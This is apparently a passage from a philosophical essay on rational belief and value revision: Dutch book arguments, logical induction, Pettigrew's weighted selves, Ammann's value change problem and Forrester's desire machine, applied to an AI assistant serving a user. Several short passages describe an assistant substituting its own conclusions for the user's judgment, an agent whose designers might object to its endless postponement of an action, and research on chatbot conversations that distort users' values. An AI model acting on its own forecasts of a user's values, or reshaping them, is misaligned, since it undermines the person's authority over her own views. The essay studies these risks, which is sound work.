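| −2 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.97 |

With a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely many times. Each time, Ana's credence returns to 0.5, and the next flip moves it to 0.67 or 0.33, so it never settles. After 10,000 flips, the gap between heads and tails averages about 80. A gap that size would make her almost certain of one false hypothesis, and later she will be almost certain of the other. She would predict the flips better if she stayed near 0.5, but conditionalization requires her to double or halve the odds after every flip, however many times she has been through the same reversal.

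A defender of conditionalization will say that Ana should have allowed for a fair coin. She could estimate the chance of heads from the proportion so far, which works for a coin with any fixed bias. But a coin might land heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, with each run five times as long as the last. The proportion of heads would then swing between about 1/6 and 5/6 forever, and so would her estimate. She can add a hypothesis for that pattern, but a critic can then look for another pattern on which her estimates fail.

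Demski isn't sure who would win this contest, and thinks there may be some very general starting point that always settles. His deeper worry is that no reasoner can include the real world among its hypotheses, because the world contains that reasoner and others like it. For example, two players of rock-paper-scissors can't both predict each other perfectly.

How much the coin example shows depends on what counts as exploiting someone. The bookmaker who buys Ana's ticket doesn't know that her credence will rise again, and if it never does, he may lose his 40 cents. Logical induction still treats his strategy as a problem for Ana, because he can win without limit while risking only a limited amount. Skyrms instead works with guaranteed losses. He concludes that "coherence entails convergence" from a theorem about sequences in which each value equals the expected value of the next. One version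 allows infinitely many bets, and a weaker one allows only finitely many at a time.

That theorem, however, guarantees convergence only with probability 1, as measured by the person's own credences. The version of Ana who is certain the coin is biased is also certain she will settle on one bias or the other. She is wrong, but she gave zero probability to the kind of coin that makes her oscillate. Her oscillation is therefore irrational by the stronger standard used in logical induction, but not by Skyrms's.

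Calibration is a further standard. A person is calibrated if about 80% of the claims she gives a credence of about 0.8 turn out true in the long run. If 90% turn out true, a bookmaker can buy $1 tickets from her at 85 cents and collect 90 cents on average. He should profit over time, though her loss isn't certain because any one ticket may not pay out.

Ana's credences about coin flips also fail this test. For most flips, she gives heads a credence close to 2/3 or close to 1/3, yet heads comes up half the time. On the open-revision view, she may notice her poor record and move towards 0.5 even if none of her hypotheses explains that record. Calibration needs a record of claims that turned out true or false. Ana can keep one for coins and weather forecasts, but it is hard to see how she could keep one for claims like "eating fish is wrong".

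### Trusting a process of thought

If Ana may change her mind in ways she can't foresee, she needs some idea of which later opinions deserve her respect. Taken without limits, Reflection would have her defer to any credence she will later hold:

P_now(X | P_later(X) = r) = r.

Skyrms derives a principle of this form by assuming that the truth about everything eventually comes out and someone settles all the bets. But if a drug would leave Ana convinced that fish are machines, she would be unwise to defer now to that later credence.

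Demski answers that a rational person trusts the next output of a process she regards as sound, not whatever she happens to believe next, and the drug interrupts that process. Logical induction is a fairly clear example. In the long run, the algorithm's credences defer to the later results specified by its mathematical definition, but not in the same way to whatever the computer stores tomorrow, since a cosmic ray might have corrupted its memory.

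Demski concedes that this distinction doesn't follow from the formal standards but is his view of how to interpret them sensibly. He also thinks that people can't fully specify their own thinking, and so may not know whether a given influence continues it or disrupts it. Ana can't tell just from whether the influence came from outside, because good thinking also draws on conversations, books and sometimes videos. The distinction explains what would be wrong with the feed if it disrupts her thinking, but doesn't help her determine whether it does.

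Combining two sound processes for revising judgments may not produce another sound one. Suppose Ana and her friend Ben each revise their credences monthly. Ben is just as careful as Ana but started from different opinions. In March, Ana's credence that fish feel pain is 0.6, and her expected credence for April is also 0.6. Ben's credence is 0.1 and likely to stay there.

If Ana woke up in April with Ben's opinions, her history would run P1, P2, P3, Q4, where the first three are her own opinions and the last is his. Neither of them has reasoned badly, but the combined sequence isn't sound, because in March Ana had no reason to defer to what Ben would think in April. If she had considered him better informed, learning his opinion would already have moved her towards it.

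An assistant with good intentions could make the same splice. It might reason about fish more quickly and thoroughly than Ana does, reach a well-supported conclusion and then act on it as if it were hers. The conclusion might meet every standard above and still not follow from her own thinking. This matters less over time on questions with plenty of feedback, since reasoners who meet the standards should end up making similar predictions, but without feedback two careful reasoners can keep disagreeing.

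### Revising what one wants

Jeffrey's picture extends naturally to preferences. In Bradley's generalised conditioning, a person begins with credences p and desirabilities v, and ends with credences q and desirabilities w. Some experience or reflection changes how probable or how desirable she finds each of a set of possibilities A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Her new credences follow Jeffrey's formula. The new desirability of any prospect X is

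w(X) = Σ [v(X and Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × q(Aᵢ|X).

When credences stay the same and only desires change, Grüne-Yanoff shows that this reduces to something simpler:

w(X) = v(X) + Σ [w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p(Aᵢ|X).

A change in the desirability of one possibility therefore affects a prospect in proportion to how likely that possibility is if the prospect comes about. If Ana's change in June was that she minded a fish's suffering less, the formula revises the desirability of her other plans as well as that of the fish dinner.

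A dinner at a friend's house with an even chance of fish, and so a 0.38 chance of fish that suffered badly, was worth −1.42. Once that bad outcome counts −1 instead of −5, the dinner is worth −1.42 + 4 × 0.38 = 0.10, and she would accept the invitation. (Bradley also normalises the scale, which can shift all the figures by the same amount but leaves every comparison as it was.)

The formula applies when conditional preferences are rigid. For example, if Ana preferred the fish baked to fried on the supposition that it suffered badly, she must still prefer it baked on that supposition after her judgments change. Bradley proves that anyone whose preferences meet this condition, along with the usual axioms, has in effect revised them by generalised conditioning. But he knows of apparent counterexamples to rigidity, and says that if they are real, the theorem describes where the method applies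 and doesn't justify using it everywhere.

His 2007 paper also concentrates on preference changes that come from changes in belief. Bradley's later comparison of three models allows fundamental desires themselves to change. In both cases, the formula takes Ana's change from −5 to −1 as given and works out the consequences, but it doesn't explain why the change should happen.

Grüne-Yanoff objects that even this assumes too much. In his example, a diner prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After trying the food, she finds that she prefers the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. To be consistent, she has to change at least one other preference, and there are three ways to do it:

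| New order, best first | Pairwise preferences reversed |
|---|---|
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 |
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 |

Bradley's model needs new desirabilities for all three restaurants as input, so it can't help her choose among these orders. Grüne-Yanoff finds this unrealistic, since people often start with a change in a single comparison and then have to work out the rest. He also objects that the model leaves out how one reversal forces others and how similar the new preferences are to the old ones.

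Grüne-Yanoff prefers a model by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that keeps as many of the old pairwise preferences as possible. This rules out the last order in the table, which reverses all of them. He defends this conservatism on the grounds that changing preferences takes effort, that old preferences may preserve reasoning the person has forgotten, and that people need some stability to make plans and remain recognisably themselves.

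Adding a measure of similarity to Bradley's model doesn't reliably fix it. Grüne-Yanoff tries one based on the total difference in desirability, but by that measure all three orders are equally close to the original. Bradley's model also can't represent a person who prefers A to B and B to C but has never formed a view on A and C. Hansson's model can, and Grüne-Yanoff thinks this matters because someone who later reverses one preference has no reason to protect another that she never held.

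These are good objections to Bradley's model as a source of advice. They weaken the open-revision view less, because Hansson's model still leaves a tie between the first two orders. Grüne-Yanoff also accepts that the diner might have a reason to choose the third. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, preferring Chinese food to one may well mean preferring it to the other. It is again up to her whether that reason is good enough.

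More recent work brings the two approaches closer. According to *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision*, minimal-change rules for preferences can yield ordinary conditioning under suitable conditions, when credences are precise. *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* uses the more trusted preference commitments as anchors. But it focuses on learning that an event has occurred, which is closer to Ana's March than to the diner's change of taste.

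### Values without complete worlds

The fixed-rule view usually starts from basic utilities for complete outcomes. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, questions whether a rational agent needs them. His target is the idea that preferences come from a computable function on complete physical descriptions of the universe. He proposes to start instead from the events an agent can think about, using axioms by Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The agent values events directly, and the values only have to fit together. If X and Y can't both be true, for example,

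V(X or Y) = [V(X)P(X) + V(Y)P(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

It may be possible to describe any event in more detail, so there need not be a complete description of the world from which the other values derive.

Demski illustrates the difference with a button. An agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does, and it can always wait another day. To calculate the utility of a complete history, a program would search for the day of the press. If there is no such day, the search never ends. But the agent doesn't need to evaluate complete histories. If its credence that it will ever press the button is 0.9, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If many days pass without a press and its credence falls to 0.6, its expected utility falls to 2. The agent can keep adjusting these expectations, and in this simple case it would press the button at once.

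On this approach, Ana never needed to assign a number to each possible life with and without fish. She has a view about tonight's dinner and perhaps a vaguer one about fishing in general. When someone mentions salmon grown from cells, she can form a new view and adjust the others to fit. An assistant could estimate her verdict from what she has said about pain and taste, but it would be estimating a judgment she hasn't made yet. Demski suggests that a person's values depend on her trust in the reasoning that refines and extends them, and that they need not come from a fixed function.

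In a detailed review in the comments on Demski's post, a reader calls the case weak. The reviewer agrees that defining preferences over the ultimate contents of physics is awkward, but says a full solution would have to explain what language describes the events and how the agent updates their desirability. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs utility functions that no program can compute.

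Demski himself also points out that, if waiting has some benefit, an agent based on logical induction might put off pressing the button forever while always giving a substantial probability to pressing it later. Its designers might object strongly to this behavior even though its beliefs would be coherent. So coherence over time is far from sufficient for an AI acting on someone's behalf.

### Every program follows some rule

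An obvious objection is that revision always follows some procedure. Something in Ana's brain produces whatever she thinks in June. An engineer can't leave revision to an AI's good judgment without programming some procedure that produces it. According to this objection, any such procedure is a rule with predictable results, so the betting argument applies after all and the rule has to be rigid.

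The defender of open revision can accept everything up to the claim about predictability. The betting argument works only if the agent herself knows how she will update, but a reasoner can follow a fixed procedure without knowing the result in advance. Ana may use the same factoring method every time and still not know, before she starts, whether 8,051 is prime.

Logical Induction illustrates this with an algorithm that sets credences much as a market sets prices. The traders are simple programs that bet on mathematical claims, and one might bet against credences that have been badly calibrated in the past. At each step, the algorithm looks for prices at which the traders' bets balance, and those prices become its new credences. Anyone can read the code, but to find out what credence it will give a hard conjecture after a thousand steps, one generally has to run it, and at the first step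 the algorithm hasn't yet done that computation.

This answers the argument for rigidity but doesn't refute all of the fixed-rule view. A stable function may well connect Ana's earlier states and experiences to her later judgments. On the open-revision view, rationality only doesn't require that she be able to state this function, or that it derive her June verdict from her January credences and basic utilities. A fixed-rule theorist could therefore replace the formula with a method of thinking, and say that Ana's values are whatever that method would eventually support. Logical induction has a fixed method, since its algorithm stays the same while its credences change. Nobody knows whether a person has anything comparable, since Ana can also change her mind about what counts as thinking well.

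An assistant isn't limited by what Ana can predict. With enough computing power and a good enough model of her, it might work out in March what she would conclude in June. The reply about predictability doesn't rule this out, or show that the forecast would be irrelevant to what the assistant should do. But the same model might forecast her September judgment just as accurately. To decide which forecast to act on, the assistant needs to know which of the two changes Ana would regard as a continuation of her own thinking.

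## The case that values themselves change

On the changing-values view, if Ana began to care less about a fish's suffering in June, her assistant has to decide whether to accept that change. It can't find the answer by looking for a deeper value that stayed the same.

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, sets out a version of this view in a series of posts, *The Value Change Problem* (2023). It has three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and AI systems are increasingly able to influence how they change. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports direct experimental evidence for the third premise. Ammann concludes that an AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. For Ana's assistant, that would probably rule out both using a video feed to soften her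 views and keeping them as they were in January.

### Evidence that values change

In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) counts something as a change in values only if it could have gone differently. If a person was bound to acquire a value, one could say she had it all along in latent form. A change can replace a value, add one or refine one. For example, someone who thought honesty only meant not lying may come to think it also rules out misleading people with true statements.

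Children provide evidence that values change. A child who loves animals and wants to be a vet may grow up to care mostly about music. If she could really have gone either way, then by Ammann's test her values changed. Someone who thinks values are fixed could say that the love of music was always there, but that claim predicts nothing, because nobody could have detected that love when she was a child.

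Ammann's other example is less convincing. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist or come to believe that only a strong state can keep violence down. The adult could have the same values in both cases and differ only in what they believe reduces violence.

Defenders of the fixed-rule view also have a better reply than appealing to latent values. A revision rule takes experience as an input, so the same rule could produce a vet from one childhood and a violinist from another. Ammann's test therefore counts against constant basic utilities, but not against a constant rule. But a rule that covers every childhood also covers those in which adults indoctrinate the child, so a defender still has to say which of the rule's results are the child's own values.

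Ammann relies most on the fact that people keep encountering things they have never considered. Artificial wombs, for instance, would raise questions about parenthood that most people have no view on yet. People can't already have a stance on something they have never conceived of, so forming one adds to their values.

This may be too quick, because existing values can sometimes settle a new case, as with the cell-grown salmon. But Ana's sense of herself as someone who doesn't eat fish may not determine whether that salmon counts as fish, in which case she will have to decide. So the argument shows that people can fill gaps in their values in more than one way, but not that they replace the values they already have.

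Transformative experiences are the usual evidence that values are replaced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, following the philosopher L. A. Paul, defines them as experiences that both teach a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and change her core preferences or goals. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. Tasting Vegemite for the first time probably only teaches a person what it tastes like.

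Paul argues that such choices don't fit standard decision theory, because a person can't assign a value to an outcome she can't imagine. She suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, describe evidence against the claim that these choices are special. In research by Messerli and a colleague, people mispredicted their future happiness about as often for ordinary experiences as for transformative ones. People can also ask others who have made the choice. Strohmaier and Messerli cite an estimate that about a fifth of parents regret having children, so someone with no reason to think she resembles those parents can be fairly confident that she won't regret it.

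A defender of fixed values can say that new parents discover what they valued all along, and that is hard to rule out. But if values do change, a person who can predict her future values still has to decide whether to choose by those or by her current ones.

### Whose values should decide

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) starts from his own long indecision about adopting a child. He valued time with friends above the time he would spend as a parent, but knew that parenthood might reverse this preference. He proposes that a person treat herself as a group of her past, present and possible future selves, each with its own utilities, and choose by a weighted average of those utilities.

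Pettigrew averages the utilities of a person's different selves, but not their credences. All of her selves want their credences to be accurate, so none can complain if she relies on her best current estimate of the facts, but they could complain if she imposed her current values on them.

Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the proposal with a woman deciding whether to have a child and settle down or to keep travelling. She used to dream of a family, now prefers to travel, and expects to prefer family life if she has the child.

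| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | |
| Settling down with a child | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Travelling | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

She should keep travelling, but only because her present self has more than half the weight. If that weight fell to 0.5, the options would tie at 1.5, and at any lower weight she should have the child. The table simplifies Pettigrew's rule, which scores each option by the values of the selves she would have if she chose it. If years of travelling kept her fond of it, her future self in that life would value it at 2 instead of 1, and travelling would score 1.9.

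Pettigrew finds few weights that rationality requires a person to give her different selves. He thinks she has reason to give more weight to selves closely connected to her, because they made sacrifices that benefit her, or because they share her memories, beliefs or values. One of his characters, Blandine, wanted for years to be a musician but has recently lost interest and wants to study physics. The philosopher Richard Brandt held that past desires should count for nothing in such a choice. Pettigrew thinks she may give them some weight, but he doesn't require her to weigh all her selves equally, since that could leave her alienated from her own decisions.

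Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that these considerations will fix the weights precisely enough, and they hesitate to bring broadly moral considerations into a theory of instrumentally rational choice. This imprecision matters more when an assistant chooses the weights. Blandine can decide how much her old ambition counts by thinking about it, but an assistant that decided this for her could in effect be choosing her career.

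Pettigrew also concedes that following his rule can lead to different decisions depending on how finely someone describes the outcomes. He proposes describing them in enough detail to include everything any of the person's selves will ever care about. If Ammann is right about new situations, nobody can write that description in advance.

### What the models leave out

Even precise weights might not be enough if the model doesn't represent whether a change would leave the person better placed to decide. Spohn (2009) made this criticism of earlier models in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*. Those models represent a person as a tree of successive decision-makers, each with her own credences and utilities. Spohn describes pairs of situations that have the same tree but seem to call for different choices.

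One pair concerns beliefs. A patient thinks it 50% likely that he has a certain disease. Treatment is worth 2 if he has it and −2 if he doesn't, and no treatment is worth −10 if he has it and 2 if he doesn't. A cheap test has a 50% chance of showing for certain whether he has the disease, and he should obviously take it.

A traveller knows that his train leaves at either 8 or 11 and thinks both times are equally likely. Going to the station early or late has the same payoffs as treatment or no treatment. If he doesn't write both times down, he has an even chance of forgetting one overnight and waking up certain of the other. He should obviously write them down. In Spohn's model, the test and the forgetting produce the same changes in credence with the same probabilities.

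A more careful model can probably distinguish these two cases. The test makes the patient certain of the truth, while forgetting is as likely to make the traveller certain of the wrong time as of the right one. Without the test or the risk of forgetting, each man's best option has an expected value of 0. The test raises the patient's to 1, and the risk of forgetting lowers the traveller's to −1. Spohn admits that finer models might distinguish his examples, but expects that someone could then construct harder ones.

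His other pair of cases concerns values, where this repair isn't available. In the first, a beautiful brochure has made him want a €3,000 holiday. He can resolve to book it first thing in the morning, or sleep on it and see whether he still wants it. In the second, he is about to walk down a street of persistent hawkers whose goods he doesn't want. He can ignore them, or listen and risk changing his mind. In both cases he can protect his present preference or expose it to an even chance of reversal. Yet he finds it reasonable to expose it in the first case, by sleeping on the holiday, and to protect it in the second, by ignoring the hawkers.

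Here there is no fact, such as a disease or a timetable, for the later preference to be right about. Spohn suggests that the missing element is a judgment about whether the later state is superior or inferior for making the decision. A person is usually in a better state to decide after a night's sleep and in a worse one while someone is trying to sway her. He doesn't think this ranking has to be objective, since someone might reasonably trust her rare moments of excitement over her sober ones. Pettigrew's weights could express such a ranking, but someone would still have to supply the ranking.

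### The desire machine

Forrester (2024) argues in *The Desire Machine* that neither the desires Ana had before a change nor the ones she has after it can supply the ranking. He is arguing against the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are satisfied.

If we judge changes in desires by the old desires, almost every change is a mistake. People tend to bring about what they want, so losing a desire usually makes the desired thing less likely to happen. By the standards of a child who wants to be an astronaut, losing interest in space is a disaster. By the same reasoning, most changes in people's desires as they grow up are mistakes.

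Judging the change by the new desires avoids this, but whichever desire people acquire, they will tend to approve of it by its own standard. Forrester imagines a choice between coming to want a trip to Mars and coming to want to take up woodworking. Woodworking is far easier to achieve, but if being easier to satisfy makes a desire better, the best desires are those already satisfied.

The desire machine is a thought experiment in which minor neurosurgery makes a person want everything that happens. Afterwards, nothing frustrates her, but she also has no reason to change anything and slides into lethargy. The operation was a complete success judged by her new desires, yet it seems clear that it wasn't good for her.

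Milder versions of the problem arise in practice with nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. One test for a nudge is whether the people affected approve of it. In a later paper, Pettigrew discusses an objection raised by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that users of the AI assistant Claude gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Their regret was a useful check on their earlier approval, but the desire machine would have removed that regret too.

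Averaging old and new desires reduces the problem without removing it. Suppose we use the weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 from the travelling example, the past and present selves value life after the machine at −1, and all three selves value an ordinary life at 1. The ordinary life scores 1. The machine life scores −0.7 plus 0.3 times the value that the altered self puts on it, so it scores higher if she values it at 6. Pettigrew could reply that the altered self shares few of the present self's values and so deserves less weight. But a five-year-old could use the same reasoning to give less weight to the adult she will become.

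### Why coherence is not enough

Another option is to count a change in desires as rational if it makes a person's desires more coherent and the new desires fit with the old ones. Coherence plausibly requires, among other things, not wanting both a thing and its opposite, wanting the means to one's ends, and not wanting something while wishing one didn't. This seems to rule out the machine, because wanting whatever happens isn't a natural extension of what most people want now.

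Forrester has three objections. The first is that as people make their beliefs more coherent, new observations keep those beliefs tied to the world, and it isn't clear what plays this role for desires. Ana can check her credence that fish feel pain against another experiment, but she can't check how much she minds their pain that way.

Judging by coherence also means accepting and rejecting the wrong things. Someone with no desires is perfectly coherent, and a tyrant's wish to exile his enemies may fit his other wishes very well. Yet an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of the ones she had at five. A defender could say that she got there by small steps that each made sense at the time. That may be true, but a feed that shifted someone's tastes slightly every day could lead them towards the machine in the same way.

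Finally, coherence would at most show that a person shouldn't enter the machine, not that she is worse off inside, where more of her desires are satisfied. If well-being consists only of satisfied desires, it is strange to advise her against having more of it.

Forrester's proposed solution is to assess how fitting each desire is. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and belief is fitting when it is true. He argues that a desire represents its object as good, so it is fitting to the extent that the object really is desirable. On this view, the more fitting a satisfied desire is, the more it adds to a person's well-being. Six satisfied desires with a fittingness of 0.8 each contribute 4.8, while twenty with a fittingness of 0.1 each, many of them for injustice or for everything to stay as it is, contribute only 2.

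The standard can vary between individuals, since it is fitting for a dog to want dog food but not for its owner to want it. But the standard doesn't depend only on what someone wants, so Forrester gives up pure subjectivism about well-being. That seems worth accepting to avoid the machine. The standard helps less with ordinary changes, because Ana's assistant could know that it is unfitting to want injustice and still not know how much she ought to mind a fish's suffering. To apply the standard there, the assistant would need an answer to the moral question that Ana was trying to settle in June.

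### Legitimacy as a standard

Ammann's standard avoids that question because it concerns how a value changed, not whether the new value is good. The term "legitimate" comes from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate even if it adopts bad policies.

Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he appreciates it. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of effort aspiration, and argues that it is a rational way to acquire a value a person can't yet fully grasp. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation system starts showing them videos about it, and within weeks they are obsessed.

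All three end up with the same harmless taste, but Elsa's change seems wrong and Daniel's doesn't. Ammann's explanation is that Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point. Finley's case has features of both. Nobody coerced Finley, but the system was probably serving its owner's commercial interests and may have exploited compulsive habits. Ana's September is much like Finley's case, so the standard gives her assistant reasons for suspicion but doesn't settle whether her change was wrong.

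Being able to change course can't be strictly necessary for a legitimate change in values, because becoming a parent can legitimately change a person's values and can't be undone. Perhaps it is enough that a person chose freely and knew that she couldn't go back. Ammann also accepts that the standard would forbid even pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the button somehow worked through a process that was legitimate for each person.

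Sharma and colleagues offer an example of a process standard applied to real conversations. They used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking among other things for users who handed their moral judgments over to the AI. They didn't treat every change in behaviour or every case of deference as harmful. Each kind of severe problem they measured occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

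But they call a value judgment distorted when it is inauthentic to the person's values, meaning the deeper principles that consistently shape her evaluations. This definition works if Ana's deeper principles stayed the same through September and the videos only led her to misapply them. If the videos changed the principles themselves, her new judgment could be authentic to the new ones. The changing-values view needs a standard for that case too.

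### A rule one level up

A defender of the fixed-rule view can reply that any such standard amounts to a fixed rule. Suppose the assistant accepts every change in Ana's values that she directed herself and rejects the rest. It is then following a revision rule that starts with her values in January, adds each new experience, and keeps only the changes that pass the test. The defender can say that this rule is what Ana really values, and that the two views differ only in how they define "values".

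A defender of changing values can answer that the test may change too. Ana might now think that only changes she set out to make should count. Later she might remember a film she watched by accident that made her kinder, and decide that her test was too strict. Strohmaier and Messerli make the same point about preferences over one's own preferences, which some philosophers have used to settle conflicts between present and future selves. Those higher preferences can also change, so the conflict may reappear among them.

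The fixed-rule theorist can then look for a rule by which Ana revises her tests, then a rule by which she revises that rule, and so on. The search may end at an unchanging commitment, such as thinking honestly about what she hears. But that commitment may be too general to answer almost any of the assistant's questions. If the search never ends, the claim that she follows a fixed rule becomes trivial again, because some function can describe any life.

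There is still good reason not to let the test change too easily, because a more thorough desire machine could alter a person's test of legitimacy along with her desires. She would then sincerely say that the operation had been legitimate. The natural safeguard is to require that any change to the test pass her previous test, but then a child who thinks a change of mind is legitimate only if her parents approve could never outgrow that test without their permission.

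## What the betting arguments for a fixed update rule prove

The search for an ultimate test could stop if rationality required everyone to revise their judgments by the same rule. There is a well-known argument that it does require this for beliefs about matters of fact, and that the rule is conditionalization. David Lewis wrote the argument in a 1972 course handout, later published as *Why conditionalize?*. It uses a diachronic Dutch book, a set of bets offered at different times, each acceptable when offered, that together guarantee a loss. The argument is only about credences, and values enter it only as the money at stake.

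### The argument in numbers

Suppose that in March a second laboratory is about to repeat the painkiller experiment. Let H be the claim that fish feel pain and E the claim that the repeat succeeds. Ana's credence in E is 0.5. Her credence in H is 0.8 given E and 0.4 given not-E, so overall it is 0.6. But she thinks she gets carried away by new studies, and she has decided to stay at 0.6 even if the repeat succeeds. A bookmaker who knows this can exploit her as follows:

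1. Before the result, he sells her a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if H is true. If the repeat fails, he refunds her money. Given E, she thinks H is 80% likely, so the price seems fair.
2. Also before the result, he sells her a ticket for 10 cents that pays 20 cents if the repeat succeeds. She thinks that is 50% likely, so this price seems fair too.
3. If the repeat succeeds, he buys a $1 ticket on H from her for 60 cents. Her credence in H is now 0.6, so she accepts. This cancels the ticket from the first step.

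If the repeat succeeds, Ana loses 20 cents on the two H tickets, whether or not fish feel pain, and makes 10 cents on the small ticket, so she is down 10 cents. If the repeat fails, she gets her 80 cents back but loses the 10 cents she paid for the small ticket. The small ticket spreads the loss over both cases, since without it she would lose 20 cents if the repeat succeeded and nothing if it failed.

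In general, the guaranteed loss is

P(E) × [P_old(H|E) − P_new(H)],

where P_new(H) is the credence she plans to have in H after learning E. Here it is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.10. If she planned to move to 0.9, the bookmaker could reverse all the bets and make 5 cents. The refund is only a convenience, since two ordinary tickets at 40 cents each have the same effect: one pays $1 if E and H are both true, and the other pays 80 cents if E is false.

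The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Skyrms with proving the converse in 1987, that no such strategy works against someone who obeys the laws of probability and conditionalizes. Without this result the argument would prove little, because a bookmaker might be able to exploit every rule in this way. If Ana conditionalizes, any bet she accepts after learning E has an expected value of at least zero by her new credences, which are her old credences given E. So by her old credences, too, all the bets she will ever accept have a combined expected value of at least zero, whereas a set of bets that loses in every case would have a negative expected value.

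### What the argument assumes

The bookmaker needs a list of everything Ana might learn, and exactly one item on it must come true. Philosophers call this a partition. In the example, she learns either that the repeat succeeded or that it failed. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* showed that when the items overlap, a bookmaker can exploit even someone who conditionalizes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

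For example, suppose laboratories in Oslo and Kyoto have both repeated the experiment. Ana knows that at least one succeeded, and she assigns a credence of one third to each of the three possibilities: Oslo alone, Kyoto alone and both. A magazine is about to report one success. If she learns that Oslo succeeded and conditionalizes on that, her credence that both did rises from one third to one half. Learning that Kyoto succeeded has the same effect. The bookmaker can therefore buy a ticket from her today for 33 cents that pays $1 if both succeeded, and sell it back to her for 50 cents when the magazine comes out.

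Ana can avoid this loss by conditionalizing on a different fact, that the magazine reported Oslo. If the magazine chooses at random when both succeed, it reports Oslo in half of all cases, and both succeeded in a third of those. Her credence stays at one third, as it should. But this requires a view about how the magazine picks its stories. That would be much harder to form for a feed that picks its videos by methods she can't see.

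Lewis's version also assumes that Ana becomes certain of the result. Suppose instead that she only hears a rumour of success, which raises her credence in E to 0.9, and that she plans to respond by lowering her credence in H given E from 0.8 to 0.6. The bookmaker can still exploit her by adding a refund to the third step, so that she returns his 60 cents if the repeat failed. Once the result is known, she has lost 10 cents whether the repeat succeeded or failed.

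Ana's loss doesn't depend on the 0.9, and would be the same if the rumour had left her at 0.3. So without certainty, the argument supports only rigidity. It gives her a reason to keep her conditional credences as they were, but no reason to trust the rumour to any particular degree. Brad Armendt showed in 1980 that a bookmaker can exploit anyone whose rule conflicts with Jeffrey conditioning, and Skyrms proved the converse for that rule as well.

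Ana might also be certain and wrong. In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla (2023) points out that Lewis's bets then no longer guarantee a loss. Suppose she and the bookmaker both misread the announcement and think a failed repeat succeeded. She sells him the ordinary ticket on H for 60 cents. When the mistake is discovered, she gets her 80 cents back, and if fish feel no pain, she ends up 50 cents ahead. Rescorla repairs the argument by having the bookmaker offer the third bet whichever result they believe, with the same refund if the repeat in fact failed. If they wrongly believe it failed, Ana still accepts, because she is certain of the refund and expects to lose nothing. She then loses 10 cents overall in every case. The argument for conditionalization therefore doesn't need evidence that is always true.

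The argument does need Ana to have a plan. Suppose she has none, and the bookmaker guesses that she will end up at 0.6. He sells her the first two tickets, the repeat succeeds, and after some thought she finds that her credence is 0.9. He now has to pay her 90 cents to cancel the first ticket, which leaves her 20 cents ahead. A definite expectation can be enough in place of a plan. If Ana gives some probability to reacting in a particular way, the bookmaker can add a side bet that he wins if she reacts differently. But the argument doesn't show that she must have any such expectation.

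So the bets count against committing in advance to a rule other than conditionalization, but they don't show that a person has to commit to any rule. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed this out and built a theory of knowledge around it. According to Kvanvig's *A critique of van Fraassen's voluntaristic epistemology* (1994), the theory holds that anyone who follows a rule for revising beliefs must follow a Bayesian one, but that people can be rational without following a rule.

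For beliefs, that is very close to the open-revision view. Kvanvig rejects it because he thinks van Fraassen's case against non-Bayesian rules is unsound. He also thinks that doing without a rule leads to a dilemma, because in ordinary reasoning new information can undo a conclusion that the old information supported.

### The same bets, used for Reflection

Van Fraassen also introduced Reflection, which requires Ana's credence in H, given that she will later hold credence r in it, to be r. In 1984, he defended it with bets much like Lewis's. The standard that rules out predictable drift is a weaker principle that follows from it. Ana's present credence in H is always a weighted average of her credences in H given each of her possible later credences. If Reflection holds, those are just the later credences themselves, so

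P_now(H) = Σ r × P_now(P_later(H) = r).

In other words, her present credence equals her expected future credence. This can be true even when Reflection fails. Suppose Ana thinks her credence in H next month is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4. Her expected future credence is 0.6, the same as her present one. But she also thinks she overreacts to news, so her present credence in H is only 0.7 given that she will be at 0.8, and 0.5 given that she will be at 0.4. She therefore violates Reflection even though she satisfies the weaker principle.

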